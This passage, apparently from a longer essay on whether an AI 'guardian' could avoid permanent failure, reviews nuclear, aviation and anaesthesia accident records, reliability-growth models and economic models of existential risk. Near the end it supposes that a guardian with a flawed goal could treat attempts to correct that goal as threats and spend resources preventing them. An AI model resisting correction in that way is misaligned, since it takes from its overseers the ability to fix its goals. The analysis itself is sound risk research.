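Nuclear power has had far fewer accidents, so its hazard rate is much harder to estimate. The worst kind is a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts. In 1975, the official US Reactor Safety Study predicted one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year.

Rose and Sweeting (2016), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, compared such predictions with actual accidents. They counted four core melts in power reactors by the end of 2011, at Dumfries in Scotland, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Over 14,766 reactor-years, that is one per 3,700, with a 95% confidence interval from one per 1,442 to one per 13,548. If the 1975 prediction had been right for all reactors, the chance of four or more core melts by then would have been less than 1%. Raju (2014) used Bayesian methods and also concluded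 with very high confidence that the accident record rules out the industry's predictions.

Three reactors melted down at Fukushima, but Rose and Sweeting count them as one accident because a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012), which leaves out Dumfries, gives a total of three to five core-damage events, depending on how one counts Fukushima.

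Defenders of the predictions reply that the method is sound but people usually apply it too narrowly. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) says that many such analyses cover only normal operation or faults that start inside the plant. A calculated failure rate can therefore be far too low even if the method is sound. *Comprehensive empirical assessment of nuclear power* (Ayoub and Sornette, 2022) attributes 95% of the risk to exogenous factors. It calculates that new designs focused on these factors could reduce Fukushima-scale accidents to about one per 300 years across all the world's reactors.

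Core melts are too rare to show whether operators learn, so Rose and Sweeting also examined lesser incidents. A list from the newspaper *The Guardian* contained 16 relevant events and showed no learning, with a steady rate of about one per 1,000 reactor-years. A longer list, compiled by the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool, showed the rate falling from 0.010 per reactor-year in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010. Total operating experience grew more than 150-fold in that time, while the risk fell by a factor of only 2.5.

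Neither list is complete. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps the reports it receives public for only 12 months, so researchers rely on press accounts and similar sources. Sovacool's list includes 54 events in the United States, but the rate in other countries would predict about 15. American reactors may have been less safe, or their events may have been reported more thoroughly.

Wheatley and colleagues analysed the events in an enlarged version of Sovacool's list that cost at least $20 million. The rate of these events per reactor fell sharply until Chernobyl in 1986, but they found no statistically significant decline afterwards. They expected the rate to stay at 0.002 to 0.003 events per reactor per year.

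After about 1980 the median cost of these events fell from $283 million to $77 million, but extreme losses became more common relative to moderate ones. The probability that an event cost more than x was then roughly proportional to x^(−0.55), so an event ten times as costly was only about 3.5 times rarer. Fukushima accounted for nearly 60% of the total cost of the 174 accidents on the list. Wheatley and colleagues note that better control of a complex system tends to suppress small events, often at the expense of more or larger extreme ones, and they ask whether this happened in nuclear power. If a guardian's safety measures had the same effect, it would have fewer minor faults without a lower risk of permanent failure.

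### Deaths under anaesthesia

Anaesthesia has a long record and a very large number of repetitions. *Perioperative and anaesthetic-related mortality in developed and developing countries* (Bainbridge, Martin and colleagues, 2012) pooled 87 studies covering more than 21 million anaesthetics. Deaths attributable solely to the anaesthetic fell from 357 per million before the 1970s to 52 per million in the 1970s and 1980s, and 34 per million in the 1990s and 2000s.

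The first fall was almost sevenfold and the second only about 1.5-fold. That could mean anaesthetists were approaching a floor, but surgeons were also operating on sicker patients by then, so the risk for any given patient probably fell more than these figures suggest.

### Four models of learning

Reliability engineers use several formulas to describe how failures become rarer as people find and fix their causes. In the table, t is the time or experience so far, and the other letters are positive constants that engineers estimate from the data.

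| Model | Failure rate at t | Expected failures up to t | Expected failures over all time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duane | Kqt^(q−1), with q between 0 and 1 | Kt^q | infinite |
| Musa–Okumoto | λ₀/(1 + λ₀θt) | ln(1 + λ₀θt)/θ | infinite |
| Goel–Okumoto | ab e^(−bt) | a(1 − e^(−bt)) | a |
| Duffey–Saull | λₘ + (λ₀ − λₘ)e^(−kt) | λₘt + (λ₀ − λₘ)(1 − e^(−kt))/k | infinite |

In the early 1960s, James Duane, an engineer at General Electric, plotted the cumulative failure rates of several machines against operating time on logarithmic scales and noticed that they fell along straight lines. Under his power law, the failure rate falls as c/t^a with a below 1, so the total number of failures grows without limit. An engineer who fits Duane's law to a record therefore assumes that failures never end, whatever the record contains.

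The Musa–Okumoto model, the logarithmic one that fitted the OpenBSD security flaws, assumes that each repair reduces the failure rate by the same percentage. Later repairs reduce the rate by smaller amounts because users run into the most troublesome faults first.

The Goel–Okumoto model assumes a finite expected number of faults, a. Engineers remove each fault when it causes a failure, and every removal lowers the failure rate by the same amount on average. The number of failures over all time follows a Poisson distribution with mean a, so the chance of never having a failure is e^(−a).

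Romney Duffey and John Saull propose a curve with a floor. Their learning hypothesis is that the failure rate λ falls in proportion to its distance from a minimum λₘ:

dλ/dt = −k(λ − λₘ)

The solution is the exponential decline in the last row of the table, with t measured in experience instead of calendar time. Duffey and Saull (2007), in *Risk prediction for modern technological systems*, claim that this learning curve is universal and can predict accident rates. *The ships impact in ground of port water area* describes the end of the curve as a region of "essentially no decrease" and says that transport, medical and industrial records all show such a region.

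If they are right, learning alone cannot give a guardian any chance of lasting for ever. But their method can suggest a minimum rate where none exists. In one version of the formula, λₘ is the rate reached at the greatest experience in the record, so a rate that was still falling when the record ended would appear to have been approaching its minimum.

### Which model the records favour

In aviation, exponential decline over calendar time fits better than a power law in experience, which would have the same exponent throughout. Going by Airbus's yearly figures, Western-built jets had made roughly 40 million flights by the middle of Barnett's first period and 130 million by the middle of his second. The risk halved in between, which on a power law means it fell as about 1/t^0.65, where t is the number of flights so far. Between 1998–2007 and 2008–2017, cumulative flights grew by only about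 60%, but the risk fell by almost two-thirds, or as about 1/t^2.3. The comparison is rough, since Airbus's figures leave out other kinds of aircraft, but the two exponents are far apart.

One reason may be that airlines kept replacing their aircraft with better designs. Airbus reports that the newest generation of jets has about a third of the fatal accident rate of the previous one. This suggests that a guardian may need new designs as well as more experience to keep its hazard falling, and each new design brings a transition risk.

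The same nuclear power data fit models with opposite implications. On Sovacool's list, the event rate fell 2.5-fold while experience grew 150-fold, which corresponds to a power law with an exponent of only about 0.18. Extended indefinitely, that curve gives infinitely many future events. Rose and Sweeting instead fitted an exponential decline to the later years, with the rate halving about every 13,000 reactor-years. Extended indefinitely, their curve gives only about 75 further events, though their 95% interval allows the rate to halve as quickly as every 6,500 reactor-years or as slowly as every 70,000. The levelling-off that Wheatley and colleagues found would fit a curve in which the rate never drops below some level above zero.

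Even for aviation, a few more decades of data might not show whether the fatal accident rate is falling towards zero or towards a floor. Suppose that traffic stays constant, and that the rate, which now produces about 30 fatal accidents every five years, halves its distance each decade to either zero or a floor at a tenth of today's level. Ten years from now, the expected five-year count would be 15 on the first path and 16.5 on the second, but chance alone typically moves such a count by about 4. After thirty years, the expected counts would be about 4 and 6, and chance would typically move them by about 2. Yet on the second path, the expected number of fatal accidents would never fall below six per decade.

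As aviation gets safer, there are fewer accidents to measure further improvement by. Still, its record shows that the risk in a complex technology can halve every decade for half a century without an obvious floor. Accident counts can't show whether the risk could keep halving for another thousand years, because that depends on physics and engineering.

### Learning when the first failure is the last

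The aviation industry learned from its crashes. Boeing counts 645 fatal jet accidents in almost a billion departures since 1959. The industry survived each one, and investigators independent of the airline and the manufacturer could often find the cause.

Nuclear engineers also learned from accidents, and Wheatley and colleagues recount several examples. Loss of control of a small experimental reactor in Idaho led to the rule that a reactor's physics must counteract any rise in power. The Windscale fire of 1957 led to multiple barriers against the release of radioactive material. Three Mile Island led to full-scale control-room simulators for individual plants. Fukushima is pushing designers towards reactors that can cool themselves for long periods without mains electricity.

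Industries learn incompletely from accidents, even when there are survivors and outside investigators. IATA found that governments completed only 63% of the reports on accidents between 2019 and 2023 in line with their treaty obligations. The proportion ranged from 81% in the former Soviet states of the Commonwealth of Independent States to 19% in Africa, the region with the highest accident rate. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences concluded that learning from nuclear accidents has been spotty, especially across national borders. Industries can also lose knowledge they once had. Duffey (2009) describes forgetting trends as well as learning trends, and Airbus warns that aviation must pass on its knowledge to 2.35 million new workers over the next twenty years. A guardian would have an advantage because it could store every lesson permanently and share it with all copies within reach.

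But the guardian could not learn from its own permanent failure, which changes the meaning of the Goel–Okumoto model. Suppose the guardian starts with some number of fatal faults, with an expected value of a, and each fault would eventually be triggered. Engineers remove a fault from an ordinary machine each time one causes a failure, but they would remove none from the guardian before its first failure, and nobody could remove any afterward. As with the hidden flaw described earlier, the inferred hazard falls only because the evidence of soundness grows, and e^(−a) is the chance that the builders left no fatal fault.

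To do better than that, the guardian has to find faults before they become fatal. If each fault independently has a 99% chance of showing up harmlessly first, and the guardian then repairs it in time, the expected number of fatal faults falls from 10 to 0.1. The chance of lasting forever rises from 1 in 22,000 to about 90%.

Near misses are one way to find such faults. If three independent barriers stand between the guardian and permanent failure, and each is down for one year in a thousand, then one of them is down about every 330 years, two together about every 330,000 years, and all three only once in a billion years. The guardian can therefore study many partial failures before a complete one. If two barriers instead went down together every 10,000 years, it would know that they shared a weakness and could look for it. A cause that took down all three barriers the first time it appeared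 would give no such warning.

Real industries collect a lot of this sort of evidence. Between 1990 and 1992, the US nuclear regulator received more than 6,600 reports of plants failing to operate as designed and 107 reports of significant events, according to a source that Rose and Sweeting quote. There were no core melts in those years.

Near misses are harder to turn into a hazard rate, because the proportion that become disasters can change. By Boeing's figures, 32% of jet accidents up to 2015 were fatal. At that rate, 98 of the 306 accidents in the next ten years would have been fatal, but only 31 were, so the estimate would have overstated the danger. In nuclear power, an estimate based on recorded incidents could understate the danger, because many incidents may be missing from the record. Core melts were only about 15 times rarer than the events on Sovacool's list, a gap so small that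 Rose and Sweeting suspect the list omits many lesser incidents.

Simulations could provide practice without the danger, and a superintelligence could presumably run far more of them than any airline does. But a simulation includes only the dangers its designers think of. The plant-specific simulators came after Three Mile Island, when engineers knew what kind of operator confusion to recreate.

### Are accidents in complex systems unavoidable?

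The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot see as they happen. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another too quickly for anyone to stop a failure from spreading. When a system has both properties, small faults that would be harmless separately will sometimes combine into a disaster. Perrow's main example was Three Mile Island, and he put aircraft in the same category.

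Adding safety devices may not help, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest. Perrow also thought that the two properties require opposite kinds of organisation, since unexpected interactions call for people on the spot who can use their own judgment, while tight coupling calls for strict central control. A guardian might avoid this conflict if its copies could think independently and still coordinate almost instantly. The problem with safety devices would be more serious, because a guardian that runs worldwide defences would be about as complex and tightly coupled as a system can be.

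A group at the University of California, Berkeley, took the opposite view after studying organisations that ran hazardous systems with very few serious accidents. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers, where planes land at short intervals on a crowded, moving deck with a young crew that constantly changes. Crews train continuously, several people watch every critical step, and authority passes from senior officers to whoever knows most about the problem. Such an organisation can be strict in routine work and flexible in an emergency, a combination Perrow had thought almost impossible.

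The Berkeley researchers chose their cases for their good safety records, and a few decades without a disaster is weak evidence about how often rare disasters happen. Carrier crews also get practice with failures they can survive, since the navy can lose a plane without losing the ship.

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. No accidental nuclear war had happened, which seemed to favour the Berkeley group, but Sagan found so many close calls that he sided mostly with Perrow. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth shot at a bear climbing the fence, which he took for an intruder, and set off a sabotage alarm connected to other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring sounded the wrong alarm. Pilots there believed war had begun and ran to nuclear-armed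 interceptors, but an officer stopped them before take-off.

Perrow's argument doesn't by itself show that a guardian must eventually fail, because accidents can be unavoidable in any one century and still become rare fast enough for the total hazard to be finite. Flying has become 39 times safer even though it is on his list. Failure would be certain if unforeseen interactions kept the hazard above a fixed level, and he gave no way to calculate such a level. But the false alarm at Volk Field came from a system built to improve security, so a guardian can't assume that every safeguard it adds will lower its risk.

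## Whether greater wealth and foresight push the risk towards zero

Accident records show that risk can fall for decades, but not what would keep it falling. Growing wealth might keep it falling, because richer people have more to lose in a catastrophe and value each extra unit of consumption less, so they should be willing to give up more for safety. A guardian acting for them might also spend on safety with more foresight than governments do.

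### Why a richer society would buy more safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner turn this argument into a model in which technology makes people richer but also puts them in more danger. The level of technology, A, is also the most that people could consume, and it grows at a steady rate. Society consumes a fraction x of that amount and gives up the rest for safety, either by paying for things like pandemic detection or by banning risky ways of producing goods. The hazard rate is

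δ = c × A^α × x^β

where c, α and β are positive constants. With β = 2, giving up 1% of consumption lowers the hazard by about 2%.

Suppose that people keep their consumption fixed as technology advances and put everything extra into safety. Then x falls in proportion to 1/A, and the hazard changes as A^(α−β), which shrinks only if β is larger than α. Otherwise a catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls towards zero, which would also destroy civilisation. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is larger and do not derive this from evidence.

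An imaginary planner chooses x at each moment, weighing consumption now against a future that the planner discounts at a fixed rate. The choice depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With γ = 1.5, someone four times as rich gains only an eighth as much from an extra dollar. Once the planner has begun to sacrifice consumption, the best choice satisfies

C^(1−γ) = β × δ × v

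where C is consumption and v is the value of civilisation's future. The left side measures the benefit of consuming slightly more, and the right side measures the harm from the added risk.

If γ is above 1, the left side shrinks as people get richer, while v levels off because extra consumption can improve life only so much. The hazard therefore has to shrink along with the left side. Since consumption grows exponentially, the hazard falls exponentially and the total hazard is finite. If γ equals 1, the hazard falls only as 1/t, and if γ is below 1, it settles at a positive floor. Catastrophe is eventually certain in both cases. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite several economic studies in support of a γ above 1.

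### The rise and fall of risk

Early on, people are poor and value extra consumption highly, so the planner gives up no consumption for safety and the hazard rises with technology. Later the planner begins to make that sacrifice, and the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, by analogy with the environmental Kuznets curve, on which pollution rises with income and then falls.

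Their simulation starts in 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. Technology grows by 2% a year, the planner discounts the future by 2% a year, and α, β and γ are 1, 2 and 1.5. The hazard is about 0.1% a year today, peaks at almost 0.2% in about 25 years and then declines. The chance of never suffering a human-caused catastrophe, counted from today, is about 65%. A sudden ten-year jump in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because humanity would spend less time in the dangerous period. They chose the constants to match Stern's estimate of today's risk and to make the curve easy to see, so these figures are not a forecast.

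In the long run, the simulated hazard falls by 0.4% a year and so halves about every 170 years. That is too slow for a guardian that starts at 10% per century, which, by the earlier calculation, has to halve its risk about every 70 years to keep the cumulative failure probability within 10%. Roughly nine-tenths of the simulated total hazard comes after the peak.

The fall also requires enormous growth. With these constants, the hazard eventually varies as A^(−0.2), where A is productive capacity, so making the hazard ten times smaller requires 100,000 times as much capacity. Capacity would have to grow by a factor of about 10³⁶ to bring the hazard from its peak down to 10⁻⁸ per century, roughly the rate that keeps cumulative risk to 10% over a billion years. Society would also devote almost all its potential output to safety, although the little it consumed would keep growing.

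Growth that fast may not be physically possible for long. If technology instead grows as a power of time, tᵏ, the total hazard is finite only if

k > (β + γ − 1)/((β − α)(γ − 1))

The published formula has α − β, evidently a slip for β − α. With the simulation's constants, k must be above 5. The volume of space a civilisation can settle grows at most as t³, so a civilisation whose output depended on that volume would be certain to fail.

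The paper's appendix has a more favourable version based on redundancy. Each unit of consumption carries some risk of catastrophe, and every additional safeguard multiplies that risk by the same fraction. With the same growth rate and γ, the hazard then halves about every 70 years, and growth proportional to t³ would be enough to keep the total hazard finite. But this version assumes that safeguards fail independently, and a flaw shared by all of them would remain no matter how many were added.

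### How large a drop a long future needs

Astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that technological civilisations pass through a "time of perils", in which they can destroy themselves but haven't yet learned to control their new powers. If humanity is in such a period, the future could be long even if today's risk is high. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) calculates how short the period would have to be and how far the risk would have to drop afterwards.

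Thorstad first assumes that every century has the same risk and the same value. The expected future is then worth only four centuries at a risk of 20% per century, and nearly a thousand at 0.1%. In either case, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth only a tenth of a century. Even if the value of each century grew as the square of time, the same cut would be worth only 4.5 times the present century at a risk of 20%.

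The result changes if the risk drops after a few dangerous centuries. For a risk of 20% per century during the dangerous period, the table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, measured in centuries like the present one.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
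| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

The cut lowers this century's risk from 20% to 18%, which adds two percentage points to the chance of survival. Humanity then has an 80% chance of surviving the second dangerous century, and the safe future after it is worth 9,999 centuries. Multiplying 0.02 by 0.8 and by 9,999 gives the largest figure, 160. If the danger lasts 50 centuries, humanity almost never reaches the safe future, so its value hardly matters.

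If the risk per century fell from 20% to 0.01%, a factor of 2,000, humanity would still last only about a million years on average. Thorstad (2023) points out in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years requires a constant risk barely above one in a million per century. That is about 100,000 times lower than the estimates of 15–20% for this century. For a 90% chance of lasting that long, the risk would have to fall from 20% by a factor of about 20 million.

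Thorstad doubts that greater wisdom would bring such a drop. Ord hopes that humanity will acquire virtues such as unity and patience. But existential risk would matter only twenty times as much to the government of a united world as to that of a country with 5% of the world's people, and less than seven times as much as to the governments of India and China, which each have more than 15%. Voters might also reject a government much more patient than they are. Settling space would reduce natural risks, but Thorstad thinks it would do little against engineered plagues or hostile AI for many centuries.

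### Thorstad's objections to the growth model

Thorstad considers growing wealth the best argument for a time of perils, but objects to the 2020 draft of the model, which Aschenbrenner wrote alone. In that draft, workers produce either consumption goods or safety, and the hazard rises with the output of consumption goods. Thorstad argues that the people most worried about existential risk mainly fear technologies such as AI and engineered viruses, which could be just as dangerous if people consumed less. He adds that a result proved for consumption, an output of the economy, may not hold for technology, which is an input.

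The draft also assumes that moving workers and researchers into safety reduces risk. But reducing some risks requires new technology that can itself be dangerous. For instance, equipment that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it.

Even if safety were easy to produce, countries might not pay for it. The draft assumes that society allocates its resources optimally, but safety is a global public good. It benefits every country regardless of who pays, so each has a reason to leave the cost to others. Short election cycles make it even harder to fund benefits that come after the next election.

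In a footnote to the 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they believe the new model withstands this criticism, but they don't explain why. The model answers the objection about consumption, because the hazard now depends directly on technology. It partly answers the objection about dangerous safety technology, because a ban can reduce risk without any new invention. The objection about public goods still applies. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume optimal policy and acknowledge that bad policy could weaken or reverse their conclusion that faster growth lowers long-run risk. They also cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley's argument that real policy is far from optimal.

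In his 2022 paper, Thorstad does not examine whether a guardian could end the time of perils. He mentions in a footnote that AI might do so by bringing civilisation under a single entity able to manage existential risks, but sets the argument aside because it raises too many questions for one paper. The later version doesn't seem to examine it either. *Summary*, Harris's outline of that version, lists only wisdom, wealth and the settlement of space as arguments for a time of perils.

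*AGI and Lock-in* comes closest to supplying the missing argument, though it isn't a reply to Thorstad. It argues that a society with a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state will eventually enter one. But a catastrophe may come first. If the chance of becoming stable is 5% per century and the chance of catastrophe is 20%, stability comes first only about one time in five. Leaving aliens aside, the paper considers it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. This doesn't settle whether anyone will build such a society, or whether it would be a good one.

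### What changes when a guardian does the spending

A guardian would remove the public-goods problem because it decides for everyone, and it could be far more patient than a government. The growth model gives a rough estimate of how much these advantages would reduce the hazard. With the simulation's constants, and once the planner is already giving up consumption for safety, the hazard is proportional to v^(−0.8), where v is how much survival matters to the planner. If deciding for everyone makes survival matter twenty times as much, as in Thorstad's calculation, the hazard falls to about one-eleventh of its previous level.

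Greater patience could reduce the risk more. If the planner in the simulation discounted the future by 0.02% a year instead of 2%, today's hazard would fall about 27-fold and the chance of lasting survival would rise from 65% to about 99%. But people would consume only about a fifth of what they could, which is less than twice the level at which life in the model is no better than death.

Safety may be much cheaper than this suggests. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use an estimate by Shulman and Thornley that $400 billion of well-chosen spending over a decade would lower that decade's existential risk from 1.85% to 1.75% or less. That spending is about 0.06% of world consumption, which implies that β is about 87 instead of 2. If β stayed that high, the 27-fold reduction would cost less than 4% of consumption. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that the estimate doesn't show whether β stays constant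 as spending rises. It would probably fall, since a sensible planner pays for the most effective measures first.

Unity and patience lower risk at every point in time, but they don't make it fall faster in the long run. The long-run rate of decline still depends on growth, which reduces only the hazards that respond to spending. The model assumes that the hazard rate would be zero if society gave up all consumption. It leaves unavoidable dangers out of the hazard rate and treats them as a reason to discount the future, so the 65% chance of survival doesn't account for them.

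A guardian's undetected flaws may be among the unavoidable dangers. If such a flaw had even a one-in-a-million chance per century of ending the guardian's protection, it would almost certainly do so within a billion years, whatever the guardian spent on other dangers. The guardian could pay for audits or new designs, but to spend well it has to know where the money would reduce risk, and it can't assess a flaw it doesn't know about.

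If the flaw is in the guardian's goal, more wealth could increase the risk, because the guardian might treat attempts to correct the goal as threats and spend its growing resources on preventing them. A separate budget for human inspectors could help if the inspectors understood what they were looking at and the guardian couldn't take the money away.

### Whether further stability is cheap

According to *AGI and Lock-in*, an institution could first invest enough to last a few decades, then use that time to make itself stable for centuries, without having to pay for permanent stability at the outset. Many of the early costs would be largely fixed, such as those of enforcing international agreements centrally or reorganising governments to check essential AI systems continuously. Once the institution had paid them, becoming a few orders of magnitude more stable might be cheap, though the paper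 adds that the cost of extra stability could also rise.

How quickly the cost of reducing risk rises depends on the hazard. Suppose that a guardian has to reduce its risk from 10% to 10⁻⁸ per century, a fall of seven orders of magnitude. Against independent hardware failures, each extra copy makes total loss rarer by the same factor, so each order of magnitude costs about the same, and all seven cost about seven times as much as the first. Finding faults by testing is more expensive, because a fault that appears a tenth as often takes about ten times as long to find. If each order of magnitude costs ten times as much as the one before, all seven cost about 1.1 million times as much as the first.

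A growing economy could pay even for that. At 2% growth a year, income rises tenfold every 115 years, so a society that always spent the same share of its income on safety could cut its risk by another factor of ten in each such period. The risk would halve every 35 years, fast enough to stay within a 10% risk budget. The full reduction would take about 800 years, by which time the society's income would have grown ten-million-fold.

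Neither calculation estimates the resources needed to remove a flaw that nobody has noticed. The claim that stability takes few resources is therefore more convincing for stored data and hardware than for the guardian's goals. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that its arguments don't identify and rule out every way an AI's values could drift.

As a guardian removes the hazards that are easy to reduce, the harder ones make up more of the remaining risk. Suppose that almost all of its 10% risk per century comes from hardware failures, and that an unnoticed flaw in its goals contributes only 0.001%. Extra copies can lower the total by nearly four orders of magnitude, but no further, because they don't fix the flaw. If the flaw were the only remaining risk, the guardian would have a 90% chance of lasting a million years and almost no chance of lasting a billion.
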